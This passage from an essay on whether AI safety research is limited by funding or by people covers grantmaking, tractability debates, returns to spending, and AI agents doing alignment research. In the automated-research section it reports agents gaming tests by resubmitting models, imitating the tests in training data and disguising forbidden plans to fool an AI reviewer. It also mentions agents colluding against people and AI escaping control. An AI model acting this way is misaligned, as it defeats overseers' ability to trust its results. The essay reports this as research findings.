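Quick checks are better than thorough ones unless a bad project does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. A project that just fails isn't that bad for a funder with more money than it can spend. But some safety projects could do harm, for example by helping AI companies build dangerous systems sooner. Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, cited Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI as one that looked terrible in hindsight. It would make sense to check potentially harmful projects thoroughly and most others quickly.

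The example also assumes that 200 proposals are waiting. The EA Meta Fund received only 12 applications a round, so it would have gained nothing by working faster.

Hazell replied to Buhl in June 2026 that funders already seemed to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier, though this was only an impression. In September, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, confirmed that it had made large changes, shortening investigations and removing steps that caused delay, especially for projects clearly above its bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving also makes much larger grants. By September, more than half of the grants over $20 million it had ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks were from 2026.

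Some of the apparent shortage of people was therefore due to slow procedure. If a grantmaker spends two weeks answering questions from a third or fourth approver, hiring another grantmaker lengthens the approvers' queue, while removing an approver frees time for everyone. Oehlsen expects the changes to let each grantmaker do much more, but says staff time is still the main limit. Coefficient Giving hasn't published how many grants each person handled before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much they have eased that limit. There is also no evidence yet on whether quicker checks have led to worse grants.

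Larger grants also make the money each grantmaker moves a poor measure of how much a new one would add. Mendel and his colleague Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. If they split the credit equally, each moved more with that one grant than the $30 million Muehlhauser expects a new hire to move in a year. But Redwood was already one of the best-known groups in the field, so Coefficient Giving would probably have given it much of that money whoever was on the team. Mendel and MacDermott may still have made an important difference by encouraging Redwood to expand.

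Small groups may gain less from the new approach. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post noted that a grant's legal and administrative costs depend little on its size, so ten grants of $100,000 take far more work than one of $1 million. A funder trying to move money quickly will therefore tend to favour organisations that can take large grants.

After his 2019 post, Alfrink suggested a way to fund newcomers with less checking at the start. One grantmaker would approve a small first grant alone, talk to the recipient regularly, and stop paying as soon as the project no longer looked promising. Alfrink had been funded this way himself. He and his funder talked for about an hour a month, and he learned that it was time to quit when the funder lost confidence and stopped paying.

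Coefficient Giving is now looking for founders through an open call, Project Tailwind, as well as headhunting them individually. The results should help settle the argument between Muehlhauser and Scher. If the call attracts more good founders than Coefficient Giving has time to assess, the organization needs more grantmakers. If it attracts only a handful, more grantmakers would mostly compete to recruit the same few people.

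## Research directions and tractability

Finding more founders, as Project Tailwind is trying to do, helps only if there is useful research for them to lead. People who doubt this research exists make three claims. Some think nobody knows which projects would help. Others think good projects exist but nobody can reliably tell good work from bad. The most pessimistic think researchers won't solve the problem before AI becomes dangerous, however much money is spent on it.

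Each claim suggests a different use for money. If nobody knows what would help, funders could pay many people to explore. If nobody can recognise good work, extra money may mostly attract bad work until funders get better at judging research. If time is too short for technical research to achieve much, funding efforts to slow AI development could still achieve a lot.

Yudkowsky held all three views in September 2021, when he answered questions from invited researchers in an online chat that MIRI later published. When someone asked how he would reassign the researchers if he could, his first reply was "I don't know". He thought more money for alignment (giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) "just produces more low-quality work". He also expected that, at current rates of progress, AI would kill everyone before researchers learned to align it.

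### Whether anyone knows what to work on

Researchers haven't agreed on how to describe the alignment problem, what its parts are, or which simplifications are safe. A funder therefore can't divide the work into parts and hire people for each, as an engineering company would. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that AI companies are building software they don't understand, as Albergotti reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). The book's chapter on how these companies approach alignment is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to its online *Resources for Chapter 11*. Alchemy took centuries to become chemistry, so the comparison partly suggests that alignment research may also take a long time.

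The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argued in 2021 that the field could use more money without first agreeing on a plan. He thought a group needs a single plan for an engineering problem that splits into parts, but not for exploratory research, and he pointed out that people at the established institutes were already working on very different things. He was fairly happy with what researchers were doing and wanted more of it. His proposals included university courses, two-to-five-year training programmes inside research organisations, and persuading well-known researchers to found new groups.

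Two people who replied to Steiner drew opposite conclusions from the field's newness. One thought the usual ways of growing a field wouldn't work when nobody knew which questions to ask. The other thought this was why many people should explore different directions separately, since sharing a textbook or supervisor might only lead them to think alike. If the second person is right, funders could pay for exploration without using up any mentors' time. But the same person conceded that exploring widely works best for people who already have some intuition about what is promising, which most beginners lack.

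A third, more concrete reply came from someone at a university safety lab, who said its projects had been waiting for over a year because it had no research engineers and too little computing power. At least some researchers therefore had ideas they lacked the resources to try. Even Yudkowsky had what he called a few stupid ideas for experiments, but he didn't know how to set up a way to try them in secret with a handful of trustworthy people. Another participant thought this sounded possible, since money could buy the computing power and finding five suitable people didn't seem too hard.

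Funders have published long lists of work they would pay for. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving opened a $40 million call for technical safety proposals in 2025, covering 21 research areas. The UK government's *Alignment Project* offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more. OpenAI is contributing about £5.6 million to the project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the fund at over £27 million, for topics ranging from computational complexity to economics and game theory.

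Some of the published problems are very precise. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out open problems for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. In one of them, two computer programs must each decide whether to cooperate, and each can read the other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Mathematicians have proved that two FairBots cooperate if they can search for proofs of any length. A more realistic version stops searching at some maximum length, and two copies of it cooperate if that maximum is large enough. Levine asks how large it must be. The answer could matter when AI agents make deals with one another, though agents that understand each other this well could also collude against people.

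These lists are strong evidence that researchers can name projects worth trying, but much weaker evidence that anyone knows which projects would make AI safer. A mathematician could be sure of having solved the FairBot problem and still have no idea whether the solution would ever prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI writes that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable", and Levine writes in a footnote that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest path may be not to build superhuman minds. A funder with plenty of money can respond to this uncertainty by supporting many directions at once, provided it can eventually tell which ones are working.

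### Whether anyone can recognise good work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mostly on theory, doubts that funders can tell which alignment research is useful. In a discussion of *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023), someone asked him how $100 billion a year could possibly lead to less progress. Wentworth compared alignment with cancer research, where heavy government funding produces a lot of useless work, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments help patients. Alignment has no comparable test, because researchers most need to know how AI systems more capable than people will behave, and those systems don't exist yet.

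Without such a test, a result succeeds if it impresses other researchers. Wentworth argued that success then depends on the judgment of the typical researcher, not the best ones. If a large increase in funding brings in people who don't understand the problem, they soon form the majority, set the standards, and advise funders on whom to support next. The few who do understand it then have to disguise their work to get grants. He was confident that a huge increase in government funding would do less than a tenth of the good it would do if benefits grew in proportion to funding, and he expected it to do harm overall because some of the money would speed up AI development.

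Wentworth thought this had largely happened by December 2024. *The Field of AI Alignment* illustrates it with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when its answers are hard to check. After a few months she realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge spot mistakes. He gets some small results, so funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but Bob stays in the field. After this happens enough times, most researchers are working on whatever is easy.

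The argument works only if Bob's problem is a dead end as well as easy. Wentworth doesn't try to show this in the post, but refers readers to earlier writing. One later reviewer thought much of what Wentworth complained about was sensible prioritisation, because people should work where they can make progress. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants.

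Other replies questioned whether alignment is so unusual. Machine learning is a huge field with much public funding, yet it advances quickly, perhaps because experiments show what works and its main conferences reject about three-quarters of papers. Empirical safety research has some of the same feedback. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that most work in any field is bad, including work on making AI more capable. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed a paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve as they grow, although both proved very important. Wentworth answered that he worried less about the amount of bad work than about its popularity. But Gao's examples were also about popularity, and they suggest that a field can progress quickly even when most of its members misjudge which work is important.

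Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, which he considered promising but too slow. He told Gao that it would plausibly be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

People also disagree about whether larger budgets make funders easier to fool. One of Steiner's critics argued that anyone who hands out a lot of money without knowing what to look for will mostly reward applicants who are good at impressing funders. Someone else replied that scarce money does more damage, because rejected applicants learn to copy whatever grantmakers seem to like, so the more people a funder rejects, the more alike the proposals become. Both effects seem real, since generous funding attracts more people who only want the money and tight funding pushes people with their own ideas to conform. Small grants with few conditions would reduce the pressure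 to conform while limiting how much goes to people who only want the money.

### Whether there is enough time

MIRI spent most of its first two decades trying to solve alignment, and then largely gave up on solving it in time. Soares wrote in 2020 that MIRI's latest research push had "largely failed". In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI's main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make some people smarter.

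The case for this rests on how soon smarter-than-human AI will arrive and how far researchers are from being ready. In late 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until human-level AI. MIRI also thought most of the field avoided the central difficulties or assumed them away.

Soares has given another reason why more people might not help much. Researchers with the vision to open up a promising direction each seem to choose a new one, so adding another doesn't speed up the others. If every direction takes 30 years, a thousand of them pursued at once also take 30 years. He accepts that directions differ in length, so having more researchers helps somewhat. If, for example, each direction is equally likely to take any length of time from 10 to 50 years, the average wait with one researcher is 30 years. With ten researchers, the first success comes after about 14 years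 on average, and with a hundred, after a little over 10. No number of researchers can bring the wait below 10 years.

But it isn't clear that many research directions have had a fair trial. Someone replying to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original lines of attack, many of them with similar backgrounds, and thought a solution within ten years was possible. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is scathing about existing research and compares interpretability to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics. Yet its author still expects people to align AI systems by experiment, much as they have made other progress in machine learning. In Yudkowsky's 2021 chat, a participant argued that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about how hard alignment was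 and how much time was left, but he didn't claim that small problems never add up.

MIRI's history is a reason not to trust anyone's sense of what is hopeless. In 2021, Yudkowsky saw little point in slowing AI down because he didn't know what anyone would do with the extra time, and he feared that frightening the public would backfire. By January 2024, MIRI had seen a better public response than it expected and was putting most of its hope in warning the public and slowing AI down. It had greatly changed its view of what effort could achieve, even though the facts about alignment had hardly changed.

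MIRI still planned to expand its research team, and one of its staff, Lisa Thiergart, argued in a footnote that research remained what MIRI did best. A pause in AI development would make technical work more valuable by giving it time to succeed. A comment on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* similarly argues that some people should keep trying, but that nobody should base their plans on success. Someone who thinks alignment research is hopeless without a pause therefore still has reason to fund campaigns for one, and perhaps some research to have ready if it happens.

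### What the largest grants show

Coefficient Giving bet against this pessimism with a $160 million grant to Resolution. The grant became public in July 2026, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) notes that Resolution had existed only since June. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, the topic Wentworth had his imaginary Bob waste time on. Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to use AI systems to speed up both.

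Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. None of the conditions it mentions concerns results. Coefficient Giving may have been more worried about Resolution finding people to work on its ideas than about it running out of ideas. The grant shows that a funder had found at least one project that it thought could make good use of more than $100 million, but not that the research will work.

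Resolution says it will use the money to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Convincingly showing that an approach can't work would be valuable, because other researchers could drop that approach and governments would have a better reason to slow AI development. But these two aims would let Resolution describe almost any outcome as a success. Stating in advance what it would expect to find by a certain date if alignment were feasible would make its results better evidence about tractability.

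The $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute is smaller, but it could test Wentworth's views more directly. Wentworth thinks people need roughly the skills of a physics postdoc to see how to approach the hard parts of alignment, and that most recruits from student groups lack them. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, as Hemmadi reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026). If the professors soon find promising problems, the field was probably short of people with their skills, and funding can bring in some of them. If most return to their old subjects, the problem may be harder than Wentworth thinks, although a semester is short and professors have other reasons to return.

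The plan ignores another part of Wentworth's advice, though. He wanted new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so they wouldn't pick up its habits. The institute will instead have them learn from and work with the people building the most advanced models.

### How much another dollar buys

The question of tractability is easier to handle as a matter of degree. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate it for problems of unknown difficulty. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, he imagines a problem that researchers will solve once total spending reaches some threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is, even to the nearest factor of ten. It is then about as likely to lie between $100 million and $200 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, so each doubling of spending adds about the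 same chance of success. In general,

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where x is the least the solution could cost, y is the most it could cost, and ln is the natural logarithm. If alignment could take anything from $100 million to $100 billion, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. The first of these doublings costs $100 million, but the one that starts from $1 billion costs ten times as much. The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

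If the problem may be impossible, each figure must be multiplied by the chance that it is soluble. If that chance is 50 per cent, each doubling of spending adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Suppose the field then spends $1 billion without success. It should lower its estimate of the chance that the problem is soluble to 40 per cent. But because it has also ruled out the cheapest third of the range, the next doubling has a 6 per cent chance of success, slightly more than before. Past failure on this scale is therefore a weak reason to give up, though continuing has become much more expensive.

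Cotton-Barratt argues that the same rule often holds for a research field, which usually contains many problems, but for a different reason. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and that all thirty are equally valuable. The first ten cost about $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Solving each group does the same amount of good but costs ten times as much as solving the one before.

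Returns to research can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried an example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, in which researchers divide their effort equally among all those they haven't solved. If returns were logarithmic, doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 would halve the value of the next unit. In the example it fell by a factor of only 1.4, but with 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the prediction. Cotton-Barratt also finds support for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals and the history of research, but none of this is evidence about AI safety in particular.

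Coefficient Giving's yearly spending was on course to grow from $168 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2026. If the rule applies to this spending, an additional dollar in 2026 is worth about a sixth of what it was worth in 2024. The extra $832 million is worth about 36 per cent of the 2024 value per dollar on average, because the first part of the increase is worth more than the last. Coefficient Giving would have to spend about $6 billion a year to achieve the same gain again.

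Strictly, the rule applies to everyone's total past spending on the problem, which grows more slowly than a rapidly rising yearly budget. If Coefficient Giving had spent $400 million before 2024, its total would rise from $568 million at the end of 2024 to about $1.9 billion at the end of 2026, and the value of the next dollar would fall by a factor of 3.4. Spending by AI companies and other funders counts too. If Mendel's impression is right that his team's impact per dollar held steady as its grants grew, returns fell even more slowly than that. Even a sixfold fall doesn't show that the money is wasted, since a sixth of a very large benefit may be worth far more than a dollar.

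The rule can fail badly when little is possible below a certain scale. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of the COVID vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody could deliver a vaccine to billions of people for that much, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference. Resolution similarly argues that it needs a "critical mass" of researchers working closely together. If it is right, $160 million for one group could do more than the same money divided among a hundred groups.

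Early work can also make later work easier. Suppose $20 million would pay for courses and shared software that make all other research 50 per cent more productive. A field with less than $60 million would achieve more by spending everything on research. A field with more than $60 million should buy the courses and software first, and each extra dollar would then achieve 50 per cent more than it would have without them. Steiner's proposals for courses and training were for investments of this kind. A new field could therefore get better value from its second $60 million than from its first, although returns can't keep rising forever.

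Spending can also do harm, which a logarithmic rule doesn't allow for. If a grant speeds up dangerous AI development, a larger grant does more harm. *Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they admit that their past efforts often went badly from their own point of view. The review counts helping DeepMind get funding and inspiring OpenAI among those efforts.

### If success depends on one insight

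The rule is least useful when a single discovery matters more than everything else and very few people could make it. Yudkowsky seemed to have a case like this in mind in 2021. He thought Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment theorist, was wrong in all his ideas but was one of the few people trying to have fundamental ideas at all. He added that "if we had another 10 of him, something might go right".

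Suppose that a few hundred people in the world could have the necessary insight, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of having it in five years of full-time work. A field of 600 researchers employs ten of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^n

where n is the number of capable people at work. With ten, it is 18 per cent. A tenfold budget could then have very different effects:

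| What the extra money does | Capable people at work | Chance of the insight within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hires only people who couldn't have the insight | 10 | 18% |
| Hires 5,400 people, who are a tenth as likely to be capable as the first 600 | 19 | 32% |
| Gives the ten enough support to work twice as fast | 10 | 33% |
| Raises pay, so that the field grows 3.2-fold with the same mix of people | 32 | 48% |
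| Expands the field tenfold with the same mix of people | 100 | 87% |

The third case uses Soares's guess that support staff and collaborators could about double the speed of a researcher with a vision. The fourth assumes that a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 1 per cent more researchers. The last is the most optimistic, because it assumes that the field can attract ten times as many people without paying more or accepting weaker candidates. If there is only an even chance that any such insight exists, all the figures in the last column halve.

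Other researchers also have to recognise the insight. In a field of 600, they might do so immediately. In the second case, the field has 6,000 researchers, most of whom understand the problem less well. If they overlooked a correct answer half the time, the chance of success would fall from 32 to 17 per cent, slightly below its level before the budget grew. Wentworth fears this outcome, but it depends entirely on how much harder good ideas become to recognise as the field grows.

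In that case, the field also hires 600 people for each capable person it gains. A recruiter who found one such person directly and persuaded them to join would raise the chance of success as much as those 600 hires, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

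## Computing power and AI researchers as substitutes for people

Funders may soon have an alternative to recruiting people, because AI systems can already do some alignment research. This could overturn the claim that money isn't what limits the field. In the earlier example of a field with 100 mentors and $120 million, $15 million went unspent because nobody could supervise more juniors. If AI agents could do useful research without supervision, the field could spend that $15 million and much more on them, even though people would still be scarce.

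AI agents that needed as much supervision as junior researchers would not raise the cap. Whether AI systems can raise it therefore depends on how much of a researcher's job they can do without a person to direct and check them.

### Fixing faults that researchers can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten common faults in language models. The faults were agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deceiving, making claims that a source doesn't support, showing social bias, revealing private information, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and hiding uncertainty. The agents worked on small models that anyone can download, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training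 adjusts).

For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received scores from three to five tests of the fault. The agents posted their results on a shared forum and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

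The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to come up with a method. They had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents found something better than the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

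The comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. The difference in cost is more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher received for eight hours of work.

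Human guidance didn't help the agents either. In 30 further runs they started from a researcher's idea, and they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. When they worked on the tendency of models to agree with users, 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one published approach. This narrow search did no harm on a well-studied problem, but it would if the published approaches were all wrong, as Wentworth believes they are for the hard parts of alignment.

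Chen and colleagues also tested a task closer to what AI companies need, in which one model aligns a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In an automated audit covering all ten faults, the resulting model scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

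### Why these faults are the easy case

All ten faults had good tests before the agents started. For example, people had already decided what counts as deception and written questions that reveal it. Nobody had to read 150 proposals to find the best one, because they could compare the scores. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous faults have no tests, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each test slow and expensive.

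Suppose that a run producing 150 methods costs $1,200, including chips. The field's 100 mentors can each spend 500 hours a year checking results, and each method takes an hour to check. If tests pick out the best method in each run, the mentors only need to check that one, so they can keep up with 50,000 runs a year, costing $60 million. Without tests, they must check every method and can keep up with only 333 runs, costing $400,000. The field would run out of measurable faults long before 50,000 runs, but the same mentors could still use far more money where tests exist.

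Agents can also cheat on tests. An AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to get another chance at a high score. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that an AI reviewer would approve it. No cheating method became one of the study's reported results, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

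Honest mistakes may be a bigger danger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Resolution's Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, argues that much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. AI systems could make systematic errors in this work that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company could then wrongly conclude that it had aligned its next model and carry on, when it could have stopped if it had known of the failure. Irving evidently doesn't think this rules out automation, since Resolution plans to use AI systems in its own research.

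### Whether models have research taste

If AI systems could judge research as well as experienced people, they could take over some of the checking too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models and safety researchers prefer the same proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, which ten researchers scored from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. They estimated that researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time.

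The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would give between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times out of 20, so this is barely better than guessing. Guessing could explain the scores of all the other models in the study, including ones from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Part of the gap arises because models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter right on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs. This bias may be fairly easy to correct.

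The figure of 77 per cent also overstates the researchers' performance. Before any discussion, and counting choices they weren't confident about, they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Another objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgements. One of the study's authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

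More time would have settled some of the disagreements, since in 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal. But in 23 per cent they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, closer to the field's juniors than its mentors. Even so, their disagreement supports the worry that people in the field can't reliably recognise good work.

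Models are better at some other kinds of judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well they design experiments on eight AI research problems, each with a clear score to improve. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing time (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on these problems has doubled about every three months.

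Models working on these problems get quick feedback on their experiments, because the score goes up or down. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance. They also didn't test whether models can pick problems worth solving. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

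Other recent tests also suggest caution. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with the research that people later published. Models often chose similar broad directions but seldom the same concrete approaches, and their more unusual proposals tended to be weak rather than good ideas that people had missed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

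Funders can already pay for AI systems to run routine safety experiments in place of people, and increasingly to design experiments towards a measurable goal. But they can't yet buy reliable advice from these systems on which goals are worth pursuing.

### The chips that experiments need

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to reason, so computing power for experiments can run short even when researchers are plentiful. Baig and colleagues describe proposals written for Anthropic's fellowship in late 2025 and early 2026, which allowed one or two people to spend $15,000 a month on computing for four months. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, a chip widely used in AI research, the monthly budget pays for 6,000 hours, or about eight chips running day and night.

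This is plenty for experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, since it would cover 12,000 half-hour training runs. But if a fault appears only after eight chips have run for a week, the same money pays for only four tests a month. An AI researcher with a hundred good ideas would then need two years to test them all.

AI companies have far more computing power than grant-funded researchers, and their lead is probably growing. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, roughly quadrupling over the year. Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and only part of that money pays for chips.

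Outside groups also lack access to the companies' models. Chen and colleagues could work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 because the study was done partly inside Anthropic, and a donation would not have bought a university that access. Some of the employers MATS interviewed said, similarly, that people can study how to build safeguards into commercial models only at the leading companies.

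Those companies use most of their computing power for other things. Gan cites a figure from Anthropic that safety received about 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. If its total computing power doubled every year, that amount would be little more than 1 per cent of the total after four years.

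### Taking computing power from customers or from capability research

Gan uses a model to examine where a company could find more computing power for safety. The company initially uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make its AI models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. Gan's model covers 18 months, from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms top human experts, and total computing power doubles every six months. More capable AI models are more likely to escape human control, but safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk at every later stage. A regulator can see and enforce how the company divides its computing power, and limits both how much service customers lose and how long any advance is delayed.

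Half of the safety learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from things like studying the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns:

speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety's share of computing power ÷ 5%)

Doubling safety's share to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only 21 per cent, and tripling it to 15 per cent speeds it up by 37 per cent.

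Taking the extra computing power from customers immediately reduces their service. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available to them once capability research is finished. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers sacrifices less if more than 63.5 per cent of computing power can serve them after the 18 months. Otherwise, taking it from capability research sacrifices less. Anthropic uses so much of its computing power for things other than paying customers that taking it from capability research would sacrifice less there in either case.

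In Gan's model, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75 to 51 per cent if customers give up 11.5 per cent of their services and safety research gets more of its computing power early on. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. These are figures for a scenario, not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 per cent, as in the same example. The model therefore can't show that the risk is high or that safety research works.

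The model also includes no researchers, so it leaves out the shortage of people. It assumes that computing power produces safety knowledge even when nobody is available to direct and check the work. If checking is slow, extra computing power would achieve less than Gan's figures suggest.

Donors can't simply buy a larger share of a company's computing power. The company has to give it up, or a government has to require the company to. Someone who thinks computing power is what limits safety research may therefore do more good by funding policy work than by paying for chips.

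### Short of money again, or shorter of mentors

Some people expect funding to become scarce again as AI systems take on research. Running many agents for a long time is expensive, and paying for more computing power seems to improve results. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent on TASTE when it used little reasoning and 60 per cent when it used the most. Mathematicians already face such costs. Scientific American describes tests in which groups of models sometimes cost almost $1,000 to run before giving a wrong answer. Abouzaid, a mathematician, worries that future grant proposals will need large budgets for AI use.

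Others conclude that the few people who can direct and check AI work will become even scarcer, which the employers MATS interviewed also expect. Both views could be right, depending on how much experiments cost.

Take the field with 100 mentors and 500 juniors again, and suppose everyone works 1,800 hours a year. Each project needs 100 hours of a mentor's judgement and 900 hours of a junior's work. The juniors can complete 1,000 projects a year. The mentors spend 100,000 hours on judgement and their other 80,000 on supervision. Now suppose that agents costing $4 an hour take over the juniors' work, need the same number of hours and require no supervision. The mentors can then spend all their time on judgement, which is enough for 1,800 projects. The total cost, including salaries, depends on how much computing power each project's experiments use:

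| Computing cost per project | Yearly cost with juniors, for 1,000 projects | Yearly cost with agents, for 1,800 projects |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $165 million | $145 million |
| $200,000 | $305 million | $396 million |
| $1 million | $1.1 billion | $1.8 billion |

The first row uses the fellowship's allowance of $15,000 a month for four months. At that price, the field does 80 per cent more research for less money, because it no longer pays juniors. Extra donations would achieve nothing without more mentors. If the agents cost more than about $86,000 per project, the field needs more money than before. In the last row, a funder with $1 billion would run out of money before using all of the mentors' time.

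In every row, each mentor can direct 18 projects a year instead of 10, if there is enough money to fund the projects. Mentors therefore become more valuable even where money is the tighter limit.

The limit of 1,800 projects would disappear if models learned to judge research as well as mentors do. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one author expected models to become much better at research with measurable results, because companies can easily train them on it. The author was unsure how far this skill would carry over to questions where nobody can measure success, and thought models would probably be much stronger already if it did so easily. Donors who expect models to get better at such questions soon have a reason to save their money and buy AI research later.

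## Where lack of money does stop work

Large research groups may struggle to find mentors, but other good projects stop because nobody funds them. The clearest cases are political advocacy, studies that cost more than an ordinary grant, and small projects whose founders the big funders don't know. Donors who save their money to buy AI research later also leave less for people who need it now.

### When FTX's money disappeared

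The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is the closest the field has come to an experiment on losing a large funder. The collapse had nothing to do with the quality of safety research, so if money hadn't mattered, losing the funding should have made little difference.

When it launched in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI.

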